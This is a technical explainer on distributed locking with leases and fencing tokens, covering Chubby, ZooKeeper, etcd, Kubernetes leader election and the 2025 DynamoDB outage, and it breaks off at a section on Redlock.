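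Storage Tank has two networks. Clients ask a server for locks over a control network, but they read and write the shared disks directly over a separate storage network. If the control network fails, a client can lose touch with the server and still reach the disks. The server then has no good way to free the client's locks without a lease:

- It can leave the locks alone, which blocks everyone else for as long as the partition lasts.
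- It can give the locks to another client, which lets two clients write to the same file without coordination.
- It can fence the client, meaning that it tells the disks to refuse the client's requests. This prevents conflicting writes, but the client's unsaved changes never reach the disk, and the next client reads an old version of the file. Programs on the fenced client may also go on using stale data from memory without seeing an error.

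A lease gives the client time to save its work. The client divides the term into four phases:

1. It works normally. Any message that the server acknowledges starts a new lease.
2. If no acknowledgement has arrived for a while, it sends messages whose only purpose is to renew the lease. It still serves its local programs.
3. If those fail too, it assumes that it is cut off. It accepts no new file operations and finishes the ones in progress.
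4. It writes all its unsaved changes to the disks.

When the lease ends, the disks hold the latest version and the server can safely pass on the locks. If a client fails to acknowledge a message, the server starts its own timer and waits τ(1 + ε), where τ is the lease term and ε bounds the rate at which the client's and server's clocks drift apart. If each clock has a drift bound of ρ = 0.001, ε is about 0.002.

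The client may reconnect while this timer is running, without having detected that it missed a message. The server must not acknowledge anything the client sends, because an acknowledgement would renew the lease. It sends a refusal instead, and the client goes straight to phase 3.

The last phase of the lease must be long enough for the client to save all its unsaved data. A client with 200 megabytes to save, writing 50 megabytes a second, needs four seconds, so under a ten-second lease it must start by about the sixth second. The client must also limit how much unsaved data it collects. If the client crashes or the storage network fails, the changes don't reach the disk, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a lease is then no better than a fence. They had proved that the server never takes locks too early, but had not yet tested the protocol on a prototype.

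### Stopping in time is not arriving in time

Burns and colleagues kept the fence as well, because a slow computer, network or disk may delay a client's command for a long time, and their clock bound doesn't cover such delays. When the server's timer runs out and it takes a client's locks, it also sets up a fence against that client so that late commands can't overwrite a new holder's work.

The drift condition has the same gap because it determines when A must stop sending writes but doesn't account for the time a write takes to reach the store. *PaxosLease in Relativistic Inertial Frames* (Trencséni, 2026) sets out conditions under which a lease alone could close the gap. In its example, space probes share a relay that executes all the commands it receives and can't identify their sender. The relay executes all the old holder's commands before the new holder's if every command travels at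 the speed of light and the relay executes them in order of arrival.

Networks on Earth queue, lose and resend packets, so they don't meet the first condition. A grantor could instead add the longest possible delivery time to its wait. B would have to wait about 100 seconds for a ten-second lease to allow for packets like GitHub's, which spent about 90 seconds in the network. But an asynchronous system has no longest delivery time to add.

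## How do Chubby, ZooKeeper and etcd build locks from leases?

If a client disappears while holding a lock, Google's lock service, Chubby, can keep the lock from other clients for up to a minute after the client's lease ends. Two later systems, ZooKeeper and etcd, do a similar job without this extra wait. Engineers at Yahoo built ZooKeeper, and the cluster manager Kubernetes keeps its records in etcd.

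The three are alike in most other respects. A small group of replicas agrees by majority on who holds which lock, and one replica leads the group and times the leases. A client normally holds all its locks under one session, which is a lease that it renews with heartbeats, instead of leasing each lock separately. If the session ends, the service frees all the client's locks.

Using one session for everything saves many messages. Burrows gives the example of a job with 3,000 processes that all need one another's network addresses. If each process looked up every address once a minute through the Domain Name System, the job would make 150,000 lookups a second. In Chubby, one renewal covers every address a process has cached, so the job needs about 250 requests a second if each process renews every 12 seconds. Renewals still made up 93% of all requests in one typical cell (a group of Chubby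 replicas), while requests for locks made up 31 in a million, or two to four a minute.

### Why Google built a lock service

Before Chubby, most of Google's systems chose a leader by improvised methods if duplicated work did no harm, and waited for a human operator if it did. Google also had a library that let programs run Paxos among themselves. Burrows gives four reasons for offering a lock service as well:

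- Many programs start as prototypes, and their developers add replication only when the program becomes important. Rebuilding such a program around a consensus protocol is hard. Electing a leader that writes to an existing file server takes two new statements and one extra parameter if the program uses a lock.
- A newly elected leader has to advertise itself. A lock service can also store small files, so the leader can write its address where everyone looks for the lock.
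- Programmers have used locks before. Burrows admits that most of them are wrong to think they can use locks correctly in a distributed system, but familiarity makes them willing to try a reliable mechanism.
- A program that runs Paxos itself needs a majority of its own machines. With a lock service the majority is in the service, so a single surviving client can take the lock and carry on.

Burrows also considered a service that would just supply votes for other programs' consensus decisions, but it would have had only the last of these advantages.

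Chubby's locks are coarse-grained, meaning clients hold them for hours or days. The Google File System, for example, uses one to appoint its master server. Clients rarely request such locks, so a short outage of the lock service delays few clients. But moving a lock to another client can require a lot of recovery work, so Chubby preserves locks when its own leader fails. For locks that last only seconds, Burrows suggests that programs run their own simple lock servers and use Chubby to divide the locks among those servers.

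The locks are also advisory, meaning that a lock conflicts only with other attempts to acquire it and doesn't prevent anyone from using the file. If worker A holds the lock on the order file, worker B waits because its program tries to acquire the lock before using the file. A third worker whose program skips that step can overwrite the file even while A holds the lock.

A mandatory lock would block that worker. Burrows rejected mandatory locks because Chubby's locks often protect data in other services, which would have needed extensive changes to enforce them. Administrators also needed to access locked files without shutting down applications. He also expected mandatory locks to add little protection, because a buggy or malicious program has many other opportunities to corrupt data.

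### How a Chubby client keeps its session

A client renews its session with requests called KeepAlives:

1. The client sends a KeepAlive to the master, as Chubby's leading replica is known. The master holds the request until the client's current lease has nearly run out.
2. The master extends the lease, by 12 seconds as a rule, and replies with the new expiry time.
3. The client sends another KeepAlive immediately, so there is almost always one waiting at the master.

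The master can answer the waiting request early to notify the client of an event, such as a change to a file in the client's cache. Chubby handles cached files much as V did, so a client that has just crashed can delay a write by tens of seconds. The master may move a lease's expiry time later, but never earlier. When overloaded, it can extend leases to about 60 seconds, which cuts the number of KeepAlives to a fifth.

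The client estimates cautiously when the lease ends, so its own count runs out before the master's. After that, the client can't tell whether the master has ended its session, a state Burrows calls jeopardy. The client's Chubby library empties its cache, blocks the program's calls to Chubby and sends the program a "jeopardy" event.

The library then tries to reach a master for another 45 seconds by default. Burrows calls this the grace period, although it differs from the one in NFS, where a restarted server waits. If a KeepAlive succeeds in time, the program receives a "safe" event and continues. If not, it receives an "expired" event, and the blocked calls return errors.

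### When the master fails

Waiting after a lease has run out makes sense because the master may be the machine that failed. Only the master can end a session, so while a cell has no master, no session ends and nobody else can take the lock. A new master starts as follows:

1. It picks a new epoch number, which identifies its period of authority, and rejects requests that carry an older one. This keeps it from acting on an old packet meant for a previous master.
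2. It reads the list of sessions and locks from the replicated database and extends every lease to the longest term that the previous master may have granted.
3. It accepts KeepAlives but no other operations on sessions, and tells all clients to empty their caches because they may have missed notices.
4. It resumes normal work once every client has acknowledged this message or let its session expire.

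In a later design, the master no longer records sessions in the database. A new master instead waits for the longest possible lease to expire before it resumes normal work, as Gray and Cheriton had proposed for a restarted file server.

Suppose the master fails when A has eight seconds left on its lease, and A reaches a new master after 30 seconds. A spends 22 seconds in jeopardy but keeps the lock. Burrows's figures suggest that the 45-second grace period is usually long enough. Elections typically took a few seconds and at most about 30. A sample of Google's cells had 61 outages over 700 cell-days, and 52 of them lasted less than 30 seconds.

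Many application developers wasted this protection by making their programs crash whenever Chubby reported a new master. Each time the master changed, one system with hundreds of machines ran a recovery procedure that took tens of minutes.

A partition looks the same to the client as a failed master, but it is more dangerous because the master is still running and ends A's session when the lease expires by the master's clock. A should therefore stop writing to the order file at the jeopardy event instead of waiting for the grace period to end. The library can't enforce this, because it blocks A's calls to Chubby but not its writes to another server.

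### The lock-delay

If a client releases a lock normally, another client can take it immediately. If the holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby withholds the lock for an additional period called the lock-delay. The client chooses its length, up to one minute. This limit prevents a faulty client from making a lock unavailable for an arbitrarily long time.

The lock-delay gives late requests from the old holder time to arrive before anyone else starts work. Burrows intended the delay for servers that don't yet check Chubby's sequencer, a string that shows which grant of the lock a request belongs to.

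A one-minute lock-delay also covers the 45-second grace period. Even if A ignores the jeopardy event and stops only when its session expires, it stops about 15 seconds before B can take the lock, as long as nothing pauses A's program. Burrows calls the lock-delay imperfect, and packets delayed for 90 seconds, like those at GitHub, could outlast it.

Clients can also use Chubby's ephemeral files, instead of locks, to show that they are alive. The master deletes an ephemeral file when no client has it open. After a change of master, these files can remain after their clients are gone, because the new master waits about a minute for clients to reconnect to their files before deleting any.

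### ZooKeeper's lock recipe

Hunt, Konar and colleagues (2010), in *ZooKeeper*, argue against building locks into a coordination service, because blocking operations let a slow or crashed client delay the others. They also object to Chubby's caching, where leases limit such delays but don't remove them. A ZooKeeper client can instead set a watch, so that the server notifies it once when a piece of data changes, without waiting for a reply.

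ZooKeeper stores small pieces of data, called znodes, in a tree like a file system's. Clients build their own locks from two kinds of znode. An ephemeral znode lasts only as long as the session that created it. ZooKeeper adds an increasing number to the end of a sequential znode's name.

For the simplest lock, all workers try to create the same ephemeral znode. The one that succeeds has the lock, and the others watch for the znode to disappear. But if 100 workers are waiting, its deletion wakes all of them and 99 fail again. Hunt and colleagues call this the herd effect and avoid it by making the workers queue:

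1. The worker creates a znode that is both ephemeral and sequential, such as "lock-0000000007", under the znode that represents the lock.
2. It lists all the znodes in the queue.
3. If its own znode has the lowest number, it holds the lock.
4. Otherwise it sets a watch on the znode just ahead of its own and waits for that znode to disappear. If the znode has already gone, it doesn't wait.
5. It goes back to step 2.

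Suppose A has number 7, B has 8 and a third worker, C, has 9. When A deletes its znode or its session ends, only B receives a notice. If B crashes while waiting, C receives a notice even though A still has the lock, so C must list the queue again before it does anything else. It finds number 7 still there and watches that znode.

Each ZooKeeper server answers reads from its own copy of the data, which may be out of date. The recipe is still safe, because a server handles each client's requests in order. When A lists the queue, the server's copy already includes A's znode and therefore every change made before it. The list may include a znode that no longer exists, which makes A wait a little longer, but it can't leave out a live one with a lower number.

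Sessions use a lot of resources because a majority of servers has to confirm each one. Apache ZooKeeper's *ZooKeeper Programmer's Guide* describes local sessions, which use fewer resources and exist on only one server, for clusters with thousands of clients. A local session can't create an ephemeral znode, so a client has to upgrade to a full session before it can use this recipe.

### Disconnected or expired?

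A ZooKeeper client proposes a session timeout, and the server limits it to between 2 and 20 ticks, the server's basic unit of time. With two-second ticks, the timeout can be 4 to 40 seconds. In Hunt and colleagues' design, the client sends a heartbeat when the session has been idle for a third of the timeout, and switches to another server if it has heard nothing for two thirds. With a 30-second timeout, the client sends a heartbeat after 10 seconds and looks for another server after 20. It then has 10 seconds to reconnect to any server in the cluster before the session expires.

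If a partition cuts A off from every server, its session passes through these states:

- **Connected.** A exchanges messages with a server and its znodes exist.
- **Disconnected.** A has lost its server. It may still hold the lock, or the cluster may have ended the session and deleted A's znode. If A reconnects within the timeout, the session continues as before.
- **Expired.** A has reconnected too late, and a server has told it that the session is over.

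Only the cluster decides when a session expires, and a client learns of the expiry only if it reconnects. Even if A does reconnect, the notice comes too late to protect the order file. According to Apache ZooKeeper's *clarify client vs. server view of session expiration event*, the client first gets the connection-loss notice, the cluster then deletes the client's ephemeral znodes, and the expiry notice comes last. B may have been using the file for some time by then. A therefore has to stop using the file as soon as it is disconnected, although it may later find that it never lost the lock.

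Apache Curator, a library built on the ZooKeeper client, tries to fill this gap with a timer. According to Curator's *Tech Note 14*, the library starts the timer when it detects that the connection is suspended, and sets it to the full session timeout. The timer can therefore end too late to protect a lock. If A has a 30-second session and takes 20 seconds to detect the lost connection, the timer ends 50 seconds after the last contact, but the cluster can give the lock to B after 30.

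After an expiry, A has to start again as a new client. Apache ZooKeeper's *What are the state transitions of ZooKeeper?* advises treating A as dead, which for a complex program means recreating its ephemeral znodes and competing again for any leading role. Library writers should report the expiry as a fatal error rather than hide it, because they can't tell what else the program was using the session for.

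### Leases in etcd

In etcd, a lease is a separate building block that doesn't depend on a connection. A client requests a lease with a time to live in seconds, and the server replies with the term it has chosen. The client can then attach keys, the names under which etcd stores data, to the lease. Each key can have at most one lease. If the cluster receives no keep-alive message within the term, etcd deletes all the keys attached to the lease. etcd accepts terms of up to nine billion seconds, or about 285 years, so the client can effectively choose the term.

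Locks in etcd work much as they do in ZooKeeper. A worker creates a key attached to its lease and waits its turn. Its place in the queue depends on the key's creation revision, which comes from a counter that rises with every change to the store.

etcd's *concurrency* (2024), a package for programs written in the Go language, combines these steps. Its sessions are leases that the client renews automatically, with a default term of 60 seconds. A signal named Done tells the program that the lease has expired or that the client is no longer renewing it. The signal can come even if every server is running. In a bug report about this, an etcd developer explained that a client may have switched to a server that a partition has cut off from the others, so that its keep-alives go unanswered.

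The package also lets a restarted program resume its old lease, for example to reclaim leadership. This avoids an election but loses the protection of treating the restarted program as a new holder.

### What happens when etcd's leader changes

When a new leader takes over, it restarts the countdown for every lease. etcd's *package lease* describes the new expiry time as the previous time to live plus an extension. Suppose A crashed 50 seconds ago and its 60-second lease has ten seconds left. If the leader changes now, B must wait at least another 60 seconds. Like a slow clock at the grantor, the reset is safe, and its only drawback is a longer wait.

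When leases are long and elections are frequent, the waiting can itself cause problems. Kubernetes uses leases to delete old event records from etcd. Red Hat engineers described a cycle in which a change of leader keeps about two hours' worth of old events from being deleted. Programs that read the events then use more resources, which destabilizes etcd and causes another election, and the backlog grows again.

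The LeaseCheckpoint feature addresses this by having the leader regularly send each lease's remaining time to the other servers. *Feature Gates*, in etcd's draft documentation for version 3.7, lists it as early-stage and off by default. Version 3.7, released in 2026, does prioritize ending expired leases when the cluster is overloaded, so that they end on time.

### What etcd's locks don't ensure

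The developers of etcd say that its locks can't provide mutual exclusion by themselves and are called locks for historical reasons. The server and the client measure the lease with separate clocks, so the server can revoke it while the client still claims to hold it. As with any lease, this can happen if a clock is wrong, the client starts counting too late or its program pauses.

For data inside etcd, a worker can make its write conditional on its lock key still existing, and etcd rejects the write if the key is gone. This check provides the exclusion and, in Kleppmann's terms, protects correctness. The lease mainly saves effort, because B waits for its turn instead of competing with A, so fewer writes are rejected.

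If the order file is in another store, etcd can't make that check. The other store would have to compare version numbers itself, and its replicas would have to be as consistent as etcd's.

| | Chubby | ZooKeeper | etcd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures the time | The master, with a cautious estimate at the client | The cluster alone decides when a session expires | The server and the client, each by its own clock |
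| What A must do on losing contact | Stop at the jeopardy event and resume only if the session proves safe | Stop when disconnected and start again if the session has expired | Stop by its own deadline, or at the Done signal at the latest |
| How long B waits if A crashes | The rest of the lease (12 s by default, about 60 s under load), plus a lock-delay of up to 60 s | The rest of the session timeout (2 to 20 ticks) | The rest of the lease (60 s by default in the Go package), or a full term again if the leader changes |
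| Rising number | Lock generation number | Number in the znode's name, or the transaction number of its creation | Creation revision of the lock key |

If A crashes just after a renewal, B can wait up to 72 seconds in Chubby with the default lease and the longest lock-delay. In ZooKeeper, B waits 30 seconds with a 30-second session. In etcd, B waits a minute with the Go package's default, or about two minutes if the leader changes just before the lease would have expired.

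## How can an expired holder still do damage?

Waiting for worker A's lease to end protects the order file only if A has stopped by the time worker B starts. B can wait out the full lease and still lose its work. A may freeze, resume after its lease has ended, and act as if it still held the lease. A write that A sent before its lease ended may also reach the store afterward.

### Two ways to lose B's order

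*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes both problems. The table below applies them to the order file. In this example, A has a ten-second lease, every clock is accurate, and the lock service works correctly.

| Second | A's program pauses | The network delays A's write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A gets the lease and reads 100 orders | A gets the lease and reads 100 orders |
| 8 | A checks that its lease is valid, then freezes | A checks that its lease is valid and sends a file of 101 orders |
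| 10 | The lease ends while A is frozen | The lease ends, and A stops work |
| 11 | B gets the lease and reads 100 orders | B gets the lease and reads 100 orders |
| 12 | B writes 101 orders | B writes 101 orders |
| 20 | A resumes and writes its own 101 orders | A's 101 orders reach the store |

Either way, B's order disappears. When A's program resumes after the pause, it runs the next instruction, which is the write, as if the check had only just succeeded. A's clock would show that 12 seconds have passed, but the program doesn't read it again before writing.

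When the network delays the write, A has made no error, and the outcome would be the same even if A crashed in the ninth second. Burrows cites this case as a reason locks are complex in distributed systems, because the late request takes effect without the lock's protection and possibly on inconsistent data.

### Why a later check doesn't close the gap

Checking the lease again just before writing reduces the danger from a pause. If A checks one second before it writes, a long pause that begins at any point in that second can do harm. If pauses begin at random moments, checking one millisecond before the write makes the accident about a thousand times rarer, because the pause has to begin within that millisecond.

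A holder that checks its lease before writing can still write after the lease expires, because the check and the write are separate steps. Kleppmann points out that garbage collection can pause a program at any point, including between the last check and the write.

A could start a write only if at least five seconds of its ten-second lease remain. A total delay of less than five seconds, whether from a pause, the network or both, would then do no harm. But A could not start a write in the second half of its lease, and the margin would be fully safe only if delays were guaranteed never to exceed five seconds. Kleppmann writes that firm limits on pauses are typical only of systems such as car airbag controllers.

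Asking the lock service instead of reading a clock does not help either. The answer describes the lease as it was when the service replied, so it may be out of date by the time A reads it, and A can also pause after reading it. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant and caught a real, unfixed etcd bug* (2026) discusses an April 2026 bug report about etcd's client library, which keeps renewal confirmations in a queue. A program could revoke its lease, wait for the revocation to finish, and then read an earlier "success" from the queue. The bug was still open in June.

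To close the gap, the store has to make the check as part of the write, for instance by comparing fencing tokens.

### What can freeze a program for that long?

Garbage collection is the best-documented cause. Even collectors that do most of their work while the program runs have to stop it occasionally. Kleppmann's example of a real system with this bug is HBase, a distributed database that has since fixed it. He cites a 2011 article on HBase by Todd Lipcon for pauses of several minutes. A three-minute pause is 18 times as long as A's lease. It would also outlast ZooKeeper's maximum session of 40 seconds with two-second ticks.

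A language without garbage collection removes only this one cause. Others include:

- **Swapping.** The operating system has moved some of the program's memory to disk, and the program has to wait until it is back. If the "disk" is really a storage service on the network, the program also has to wait for the network.
- **A busy processor.** Too many other programs are competing for time on the same machine.
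- **A stop signal.** Someone sends the process SIGSTOP, a Unix signal that freezes it until another signal lets it continue.
- **A suspended virtual machine.** The host may suspend a whole virtual machine, for example while moving it to other hardware. Everything inside stops together, including any program meant to watch the lease.

### How often did etcd's locks fail?

Jepsen, a company that tests distributed systems by injecting faults, measured this damage in its report *etcd 3.4.3* (2020). Five processes shared a set of numbers stored outside etcd. To add a number, a process took an etcd lock, read the set, and about a second later wrote the whole set back with its number added. With two-second leases and process pauses every five seconds, about 18% of the updates that had apparently succeeded were missing at the end.

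Jepsen injected faults into the etcd cluster, not into the processes using the locks. A frozen server can't handle renewals, so a process could lose its lease during its one second of work and write anyway. Even on healthy clusters, locks with leases of one to three seconds generally failed within a few minutes.

A bug in etcd made the results worse. A process waiting for a lock could lose its lease before its turn came, and the server would still tell it that it had the lock. etcd's maintainers had fixed this by the end of January 2020. They also agreed that their documentation gave a misleading example of how to use locks.

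The 18% comes from testing a version with a known bug, under very short leases and frequent faults, so it is not an estimate of what an ordinary user would lose. Jepsen expected that fixing the bug, using longer leases and tuning carefully would make failures rarer but not eliminate them.

When Jepsen moved the set into etcd and made each write conditional on the lock key, it found no lost updates. But the condition protects one write at a time, so a process that needs several writes can lose its lock partway through and leave the data inconsistent.

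In 2025, etcd's developers published results from a much larger round of fault testing, which simulated four and a half years of use in 830 hours. The faults included frozen threads and irregular clocks, and the tests found new bugs in watches and storage. The published results don't include a lock test, so they give no failure rate for locks since the fix.

Two small programs in etcd's source code let a user reproduce the problem. The first client takes a lock and waits for a key press. The user revokes that client's lease and starts a second client, which takes the lock and writes to a small store. When the user presses a key, the first client resumes and tries to write with its old lease. The store in this demonstration compares version numbers, so it refuses the write.

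### One leader on record, perhaps two at work

Kubernetes runs several copies of its control programs, which compete for a lease through a shared library. The copy that holds the lease is supposed to act as leader while the others stand by. The library's documentation, *package leaderelection*, warns that the library "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader".

By default, a leader that can't renew its lease keeps trying for 10 seconds and then gives up. A standby waits until it has seen no change in the lease record for 15 seconds by its own clock before trying to take over. Neither relies on the times written in the record. The ratio of 15 to 10 allows one clock to run up to about 1.5 times as fast as the other, which is a drift bound of ρ = 0.2, or a 20% error in each clock.

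That allows generously for bad clocks, but it doesn't cover long pauses. If a leader freezes for 30 seconds just after renewing its lease, a standby can take over after about 15 seconds. When the old leader resumes, it continues its unfinished work until the library detects that the lease has been lost.

Even without a pause, the part of a program that renews the lease may stop before the parts that do the work. Kubernetes' own components deal with this by exiting as soon as they lose the lease, which ends all their tasks together. As a backup, the library has a health check that fails if a leader loses its lease but keeps running, so that the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages each machine, can shut it down.

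*KEP-5366* (2025), a Kubernetes design proposal, aims to make handovers faster by having the controller manager release its lease when it shuts down, instead of leaving the standby to wait for the lease to expire. The controller manager may release the lease only after all its tasks have finished, because an early release could briefly produce two leaders. The proposal rates this loss of mutual exclusion as a high-severity risk. If this happens, the proposed remedy is to turn the feature off and return to waiting for expiry.

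A reader of the Kubernetes user documentation could miss this risk. *Coordinated Leader Election* says that only one copy "actively performs control tasks at a time", but the mechanism it describes ensures only that the lease record names one leader. When several copies try to claim an expired lease, Kubernetes accepts only one of their updates. A former leader may still be finishing its work at that point.

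### An old plan at Amazon

On the night of 19 October 2025, a delay between a check and a write caused customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) to lose access to DynamoDB, its database service, in the Northern Virginia region, although no lease failed at that point. The outage lasted almost three hours and spread to many services that depend on DynamoDB.

Customers' programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* explains that a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to publish. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the system survives the loss of any one of them. The failure went as follows:

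1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began updating the service's addresses one by one. It ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them quickly and started to clean up old plans.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its much older one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was out of date.
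4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The regional address was left with no machines behind it, and the automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand.

This was a stale check, not a lease failure. The Enactors used an expiring lock for each group of addresses, and it worked. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described the lock in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. It was a DNS record containing the holder's name and an expiry time. Every update began by deleting and recreating this record, in the same transaction as the changes. If the record no longer matched what the Enactor expected, the whole update failed.

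The system checked the lock as part of each write, so an Enactor that had lost its lock couldn't write. It checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check failed to stop the delayed Enactor, which still held the lock when it wrote but had an out-of-date plan.

The lock may have contributed to the delay. Computer Enhance's *dynamodb dont leave me hanging* interprets Howard's talk to mean that competition for locks held up one Enactor until another assumed that the first one's plan could no longer be in use. The article also criticizes the hour-long talk for spending only 12 seconds on the bug.

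AWS built a formal model of this part of DynamoDB, like the one Trencséni checked for PaxosLease, only after the outage. According to Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), the model showed that the original design did not have the race condition and that later changes had introduced it. Modelling only the original design would have missed the bug.

Leases did cause trouble later that night, by expiring too soon. EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server and starts new virtual machines only on servers with a current lease. Renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out during the outage, although virtual machines already running kept working. When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., EC2 had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.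 Engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the lease managers at 4:14, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

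## What does a fencing token add, and when is it needed?

Worker A's late write could erase worker B's order because the request contained no sign that A's lease had ended. A fencing token is a number that increases with every lease grant. When requests include this token, the store can detect and refuse a request from an older grant without reading a clock or contacting the grantor.

### The algorithm

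1. The grantor keeps a counter. Whenever it grants the lease to a worker, it raises the counter and gives that worker the new value, t. A renewal leaves t unchanged.
2. The holder sends t with every request it makes under the lease, reads as well as writes.
3. The store keeps h, the highest token it has received. If a request arrives with t < h, the store refuses it. Otherwise the store sets h to t and carries out the request.

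The store has to compare the token and perform the write as one atomic step, handling no other request in between. Otherwise it could compare A's token, stall, carry out a write from B and then finish A's write, and the gap between check and write would only have moved from the worker to the store.

Kleppmann illustrates the method with tokens 33 and 34. In the order file example, A reads 100 orders under token 33 and freezes until its lease expires. B gets the lease with token 34, reads 100 orders and writes 101. When A resumes and sends its 101 orders, the request still carries 33, so the store refuses it and B's order survives. A can then get a new lease with token 35, read 101 orders and write 102. The store would also have refused A's write if the network had delayed it instead.

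The store never accepts a request with a lower token than one it has already accepted. Every request it accepts under token 33 therefore comes before every request it accepts under token 34, and B never works from a copy that A can still change. This holds however long A is paused and however wrong the clocks are. Safety now depends on a counter that never goes backwards, rather than on clocks and message delays as it does with a lease alone. The clocks affect only how soon B gets the lease.

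Like a fencing token, the fence in IBM's Storage Tank made the disks refuse an old holder's requests, but the server had to reach the disks to set up the fence. A token needs no separate setup message because the new holder's first request carries the new number.

### From Chubby to ZooKeeper and etcd

Burrows described the idea in his 2006 paper on Chubby, more than nine years before Kleppmann's article. A newly elected leader sends the lock acquisition count with each write, and an if-statement in the file server rejects the write if the count is lower than the current one.

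Chubby's more general version is the sequencer, which a lock holder can request at any time and pass to the servers it uses. It contains the lock's name, mode (exclusive or shared) and generation number, which rises each time the lock goes from free to held. A server should reject a request if the sequencer is out of date or has the wrong mode, for instance if a client with a shared lock tries to write.

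A server with its own Chubby session can compare a sequencer with its cached copy of Chubby's data, and so may detect a new grant before the new holder sends it anything. Other servers compare the sequencer with the most recent one they have received, as in Kleppmann's scheme. Burrows wanted to avoid adding sequence numbers to every message in a large existing system, and sequencers add a string only to the messages that rely on a lock. Even so, he expected important protocols to change slowly, so Chubby also has the lock-delay.

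ZooKeeper and etcd already keep counters that can serve as tokens. For ZooKeeper, Kleppmann suggests the transaction number (zxid) or a znode's version number. The version number works only if the lock keeps a single znode and updates it at every grant, because a new znode's version starts at zero. HackerNoon's *The fencing gap* uses the number at the end of the znode's name in ZooKeeper's queue recipe. A worker gets this number when it joins the queue, perhaps long before it gets the lock, but the queue moves in order, so each new holder has a higher number than the last.

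In etcd, the creation revision of the lock key works as a fencing token for the same reason. Every change to etcd's store raises the revision, so one holder may have 33 and the next 57. The gap doesn't matter, because the protected store only checks which number is higher.

A program can also make its own tokens, but it has to issue each token in the same step that grants the lock. *Distributed locks and fencing tokens*, a programming blog post, suggests taking a lock in Redis and getting the token from a separate Redis counter. Suppose A takes the lock and freezes before it reaches the counter. Its lock expires, and B takes the lock and gets token 34. A then resumes and gets token 35. A now has the higher token even though its lock has expired, so once A writes, the store refuses B's writes.

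### A late write can still succeed

The store refuses token 33 only once it has received 34. Suppose A sends its write in the ninth second of a ten-second lease and the write arrives half a second after the lease ends. If B has not yet contacted the store, 33 is still the highest token the store has received, so it accepts the write.

This does no harm if B's read comes later, because B then reads 101 orders, including A's. It can do harm if workers attach tokens only to their writes:

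1. In second 11, B gets the lease with token 34 and reads 100 orders. The read carries no token, so the store's highest number stays at 33.
2. Half a second later, A's delayed write arrives with token 33. The store accepts it, and the file has 101 orders.
3. In second 12, B writes its own 101 orders with token 34. The store accepts this too, and A's order is gone.

If B's read had carried token 34, the store would have refused A's write. Kleppmann first describes the token as part of every write request, but at the end he advises enforcing it on all accesses under the lock. A worker that reads, edits and writes back needs the store to check the token on reads as well as writes.

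The token puts requests in order but doesn't enforce the deadline. If nobody takes the lease after A, the store never receives a higher number, so it keeps accepting A's writes after the lease expires. That is harmless if the lease exists only to stop two workers from writing at the same time. If A's right to write must end at a set time whether or not anyone replaces it, the store also has to check the expiry. etcd comes close to this for its own data, because a write that depends on the lock key fails once etcd has deleted the key, even if no other worker is waiting.

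### Half-finished work and several stores

A token can also stop a worker partway through a job. Suppose A has to move an order from a file of open orders to a file of shipped ones. It adds the order to the shipped file and freezes. B takes over with token 34 and reads both files. When A resumes and tries to delete the order from the open file, the store correctly refuses, but A's first write remains, so the order stays in both files. B has to recognize the unfinished move and either complete it or reverse it.

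Burrows describes how to make such damage recognizable. A Chubby client uses an open file through a reference called a handle. If an operation fails because the session has expired, all later operations through the same handle fail too. An outage can therefore cut off the end of a series of changes but can't remove one from the middle, so a client can mark the series as complete with a final write. A worker with a fencing token can do the same in a single store if it waits for each reply before sending the next request. B then ignores or repairs any series that lacks the final write. A database avoids the problem if it checks the token and makes all the changes in one transaction.

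When there are several stores, each keeps its own highest number. Suppose the orders are in one store and the stock counts in another. B writes to the order store with token 34, but hasn't yet contacted the stock store. A's old request with token 33 fails at the order store and succeeds at the stock store, which may leave a stock count that doesn't match the orders. B can prevent this by sending its token to both stores and waiting for both to confirm before it does any work. This reduces availability, because B can't start while either store is unreachable.

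The same thing can happen inside one store with several replicas. If B's write has reached two of them and A's request goes to the third, the third may still accept token 33. To prevent this, the store has to be linearizable, meaning it behaves as if there were one copy of the data and each operation happened at a single instant.

Some resources can't compare fencing tokens. A mail server sends whatever message it receives, and a motor turns when current flows. A program in front of such a resource could check tokens for it, but this works only if every command goes through the program and none can be delayed between the program and the resource.

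### Four small models

Lorin Hochstein tested the step from locks to leases to fencing tokens in *Locks, leases, fencing tokens, FizzBee!* (Surfing Complexity, 2025). He used four models written in FizzBee, a language for describing a system so that a model checker can search its possible states. Each model had two processes, which could never be allowed into the critical section at the same time. The critical section is the part of a program that needs exclusive access.

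| Model | What the checker found |
|---|---|
| No lock | Both processes enter the critical section |
| Lock without expiry | Exclusion holds, but a process that crashes with the lock blocks the other forever |
| Lease of ten time units | No process waits forever, but both can be in the critical section |
| Lease with a fencing token | Both can still be in the critical section |

In the lease model, both processes read the same perfect clock, and each checks that it still holds the lease before entering the critical section. Mutual exclusion fails anyway, because the lease can expire between the check and the work.

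With fencing tokens, a process may enter only if its token is higher than any the resource has already received. When Hochstein modeled this rule, a model checker found that the process with the lower token can arrive just before the other one. Both comparisons then succeed, and the second process enters while the first is still inside. Hochstein asked Kleppmann about this case, and Kleppmann agreed that fencing tokens don't prevent it.

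A reader objected in the comments that two processes can never control the resource at the same time, because it accepts commands only from the holder of the highest token it has seen. Hochstein replied that their work can still overlap. They are describing different guarantees. Hochstein's model compares tokens once, when a process enters, and the process stays inside for a while afterwards. The order file's store compares them at every request, and each request takes effect at one instant, so A can't make any more changes once B has contacted the store. That is enough for the order file, but not for a crane that checks a token and then swings for 20 seconds, because a command with a higher token could arrive mid-swing.

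### Redlock's five servers

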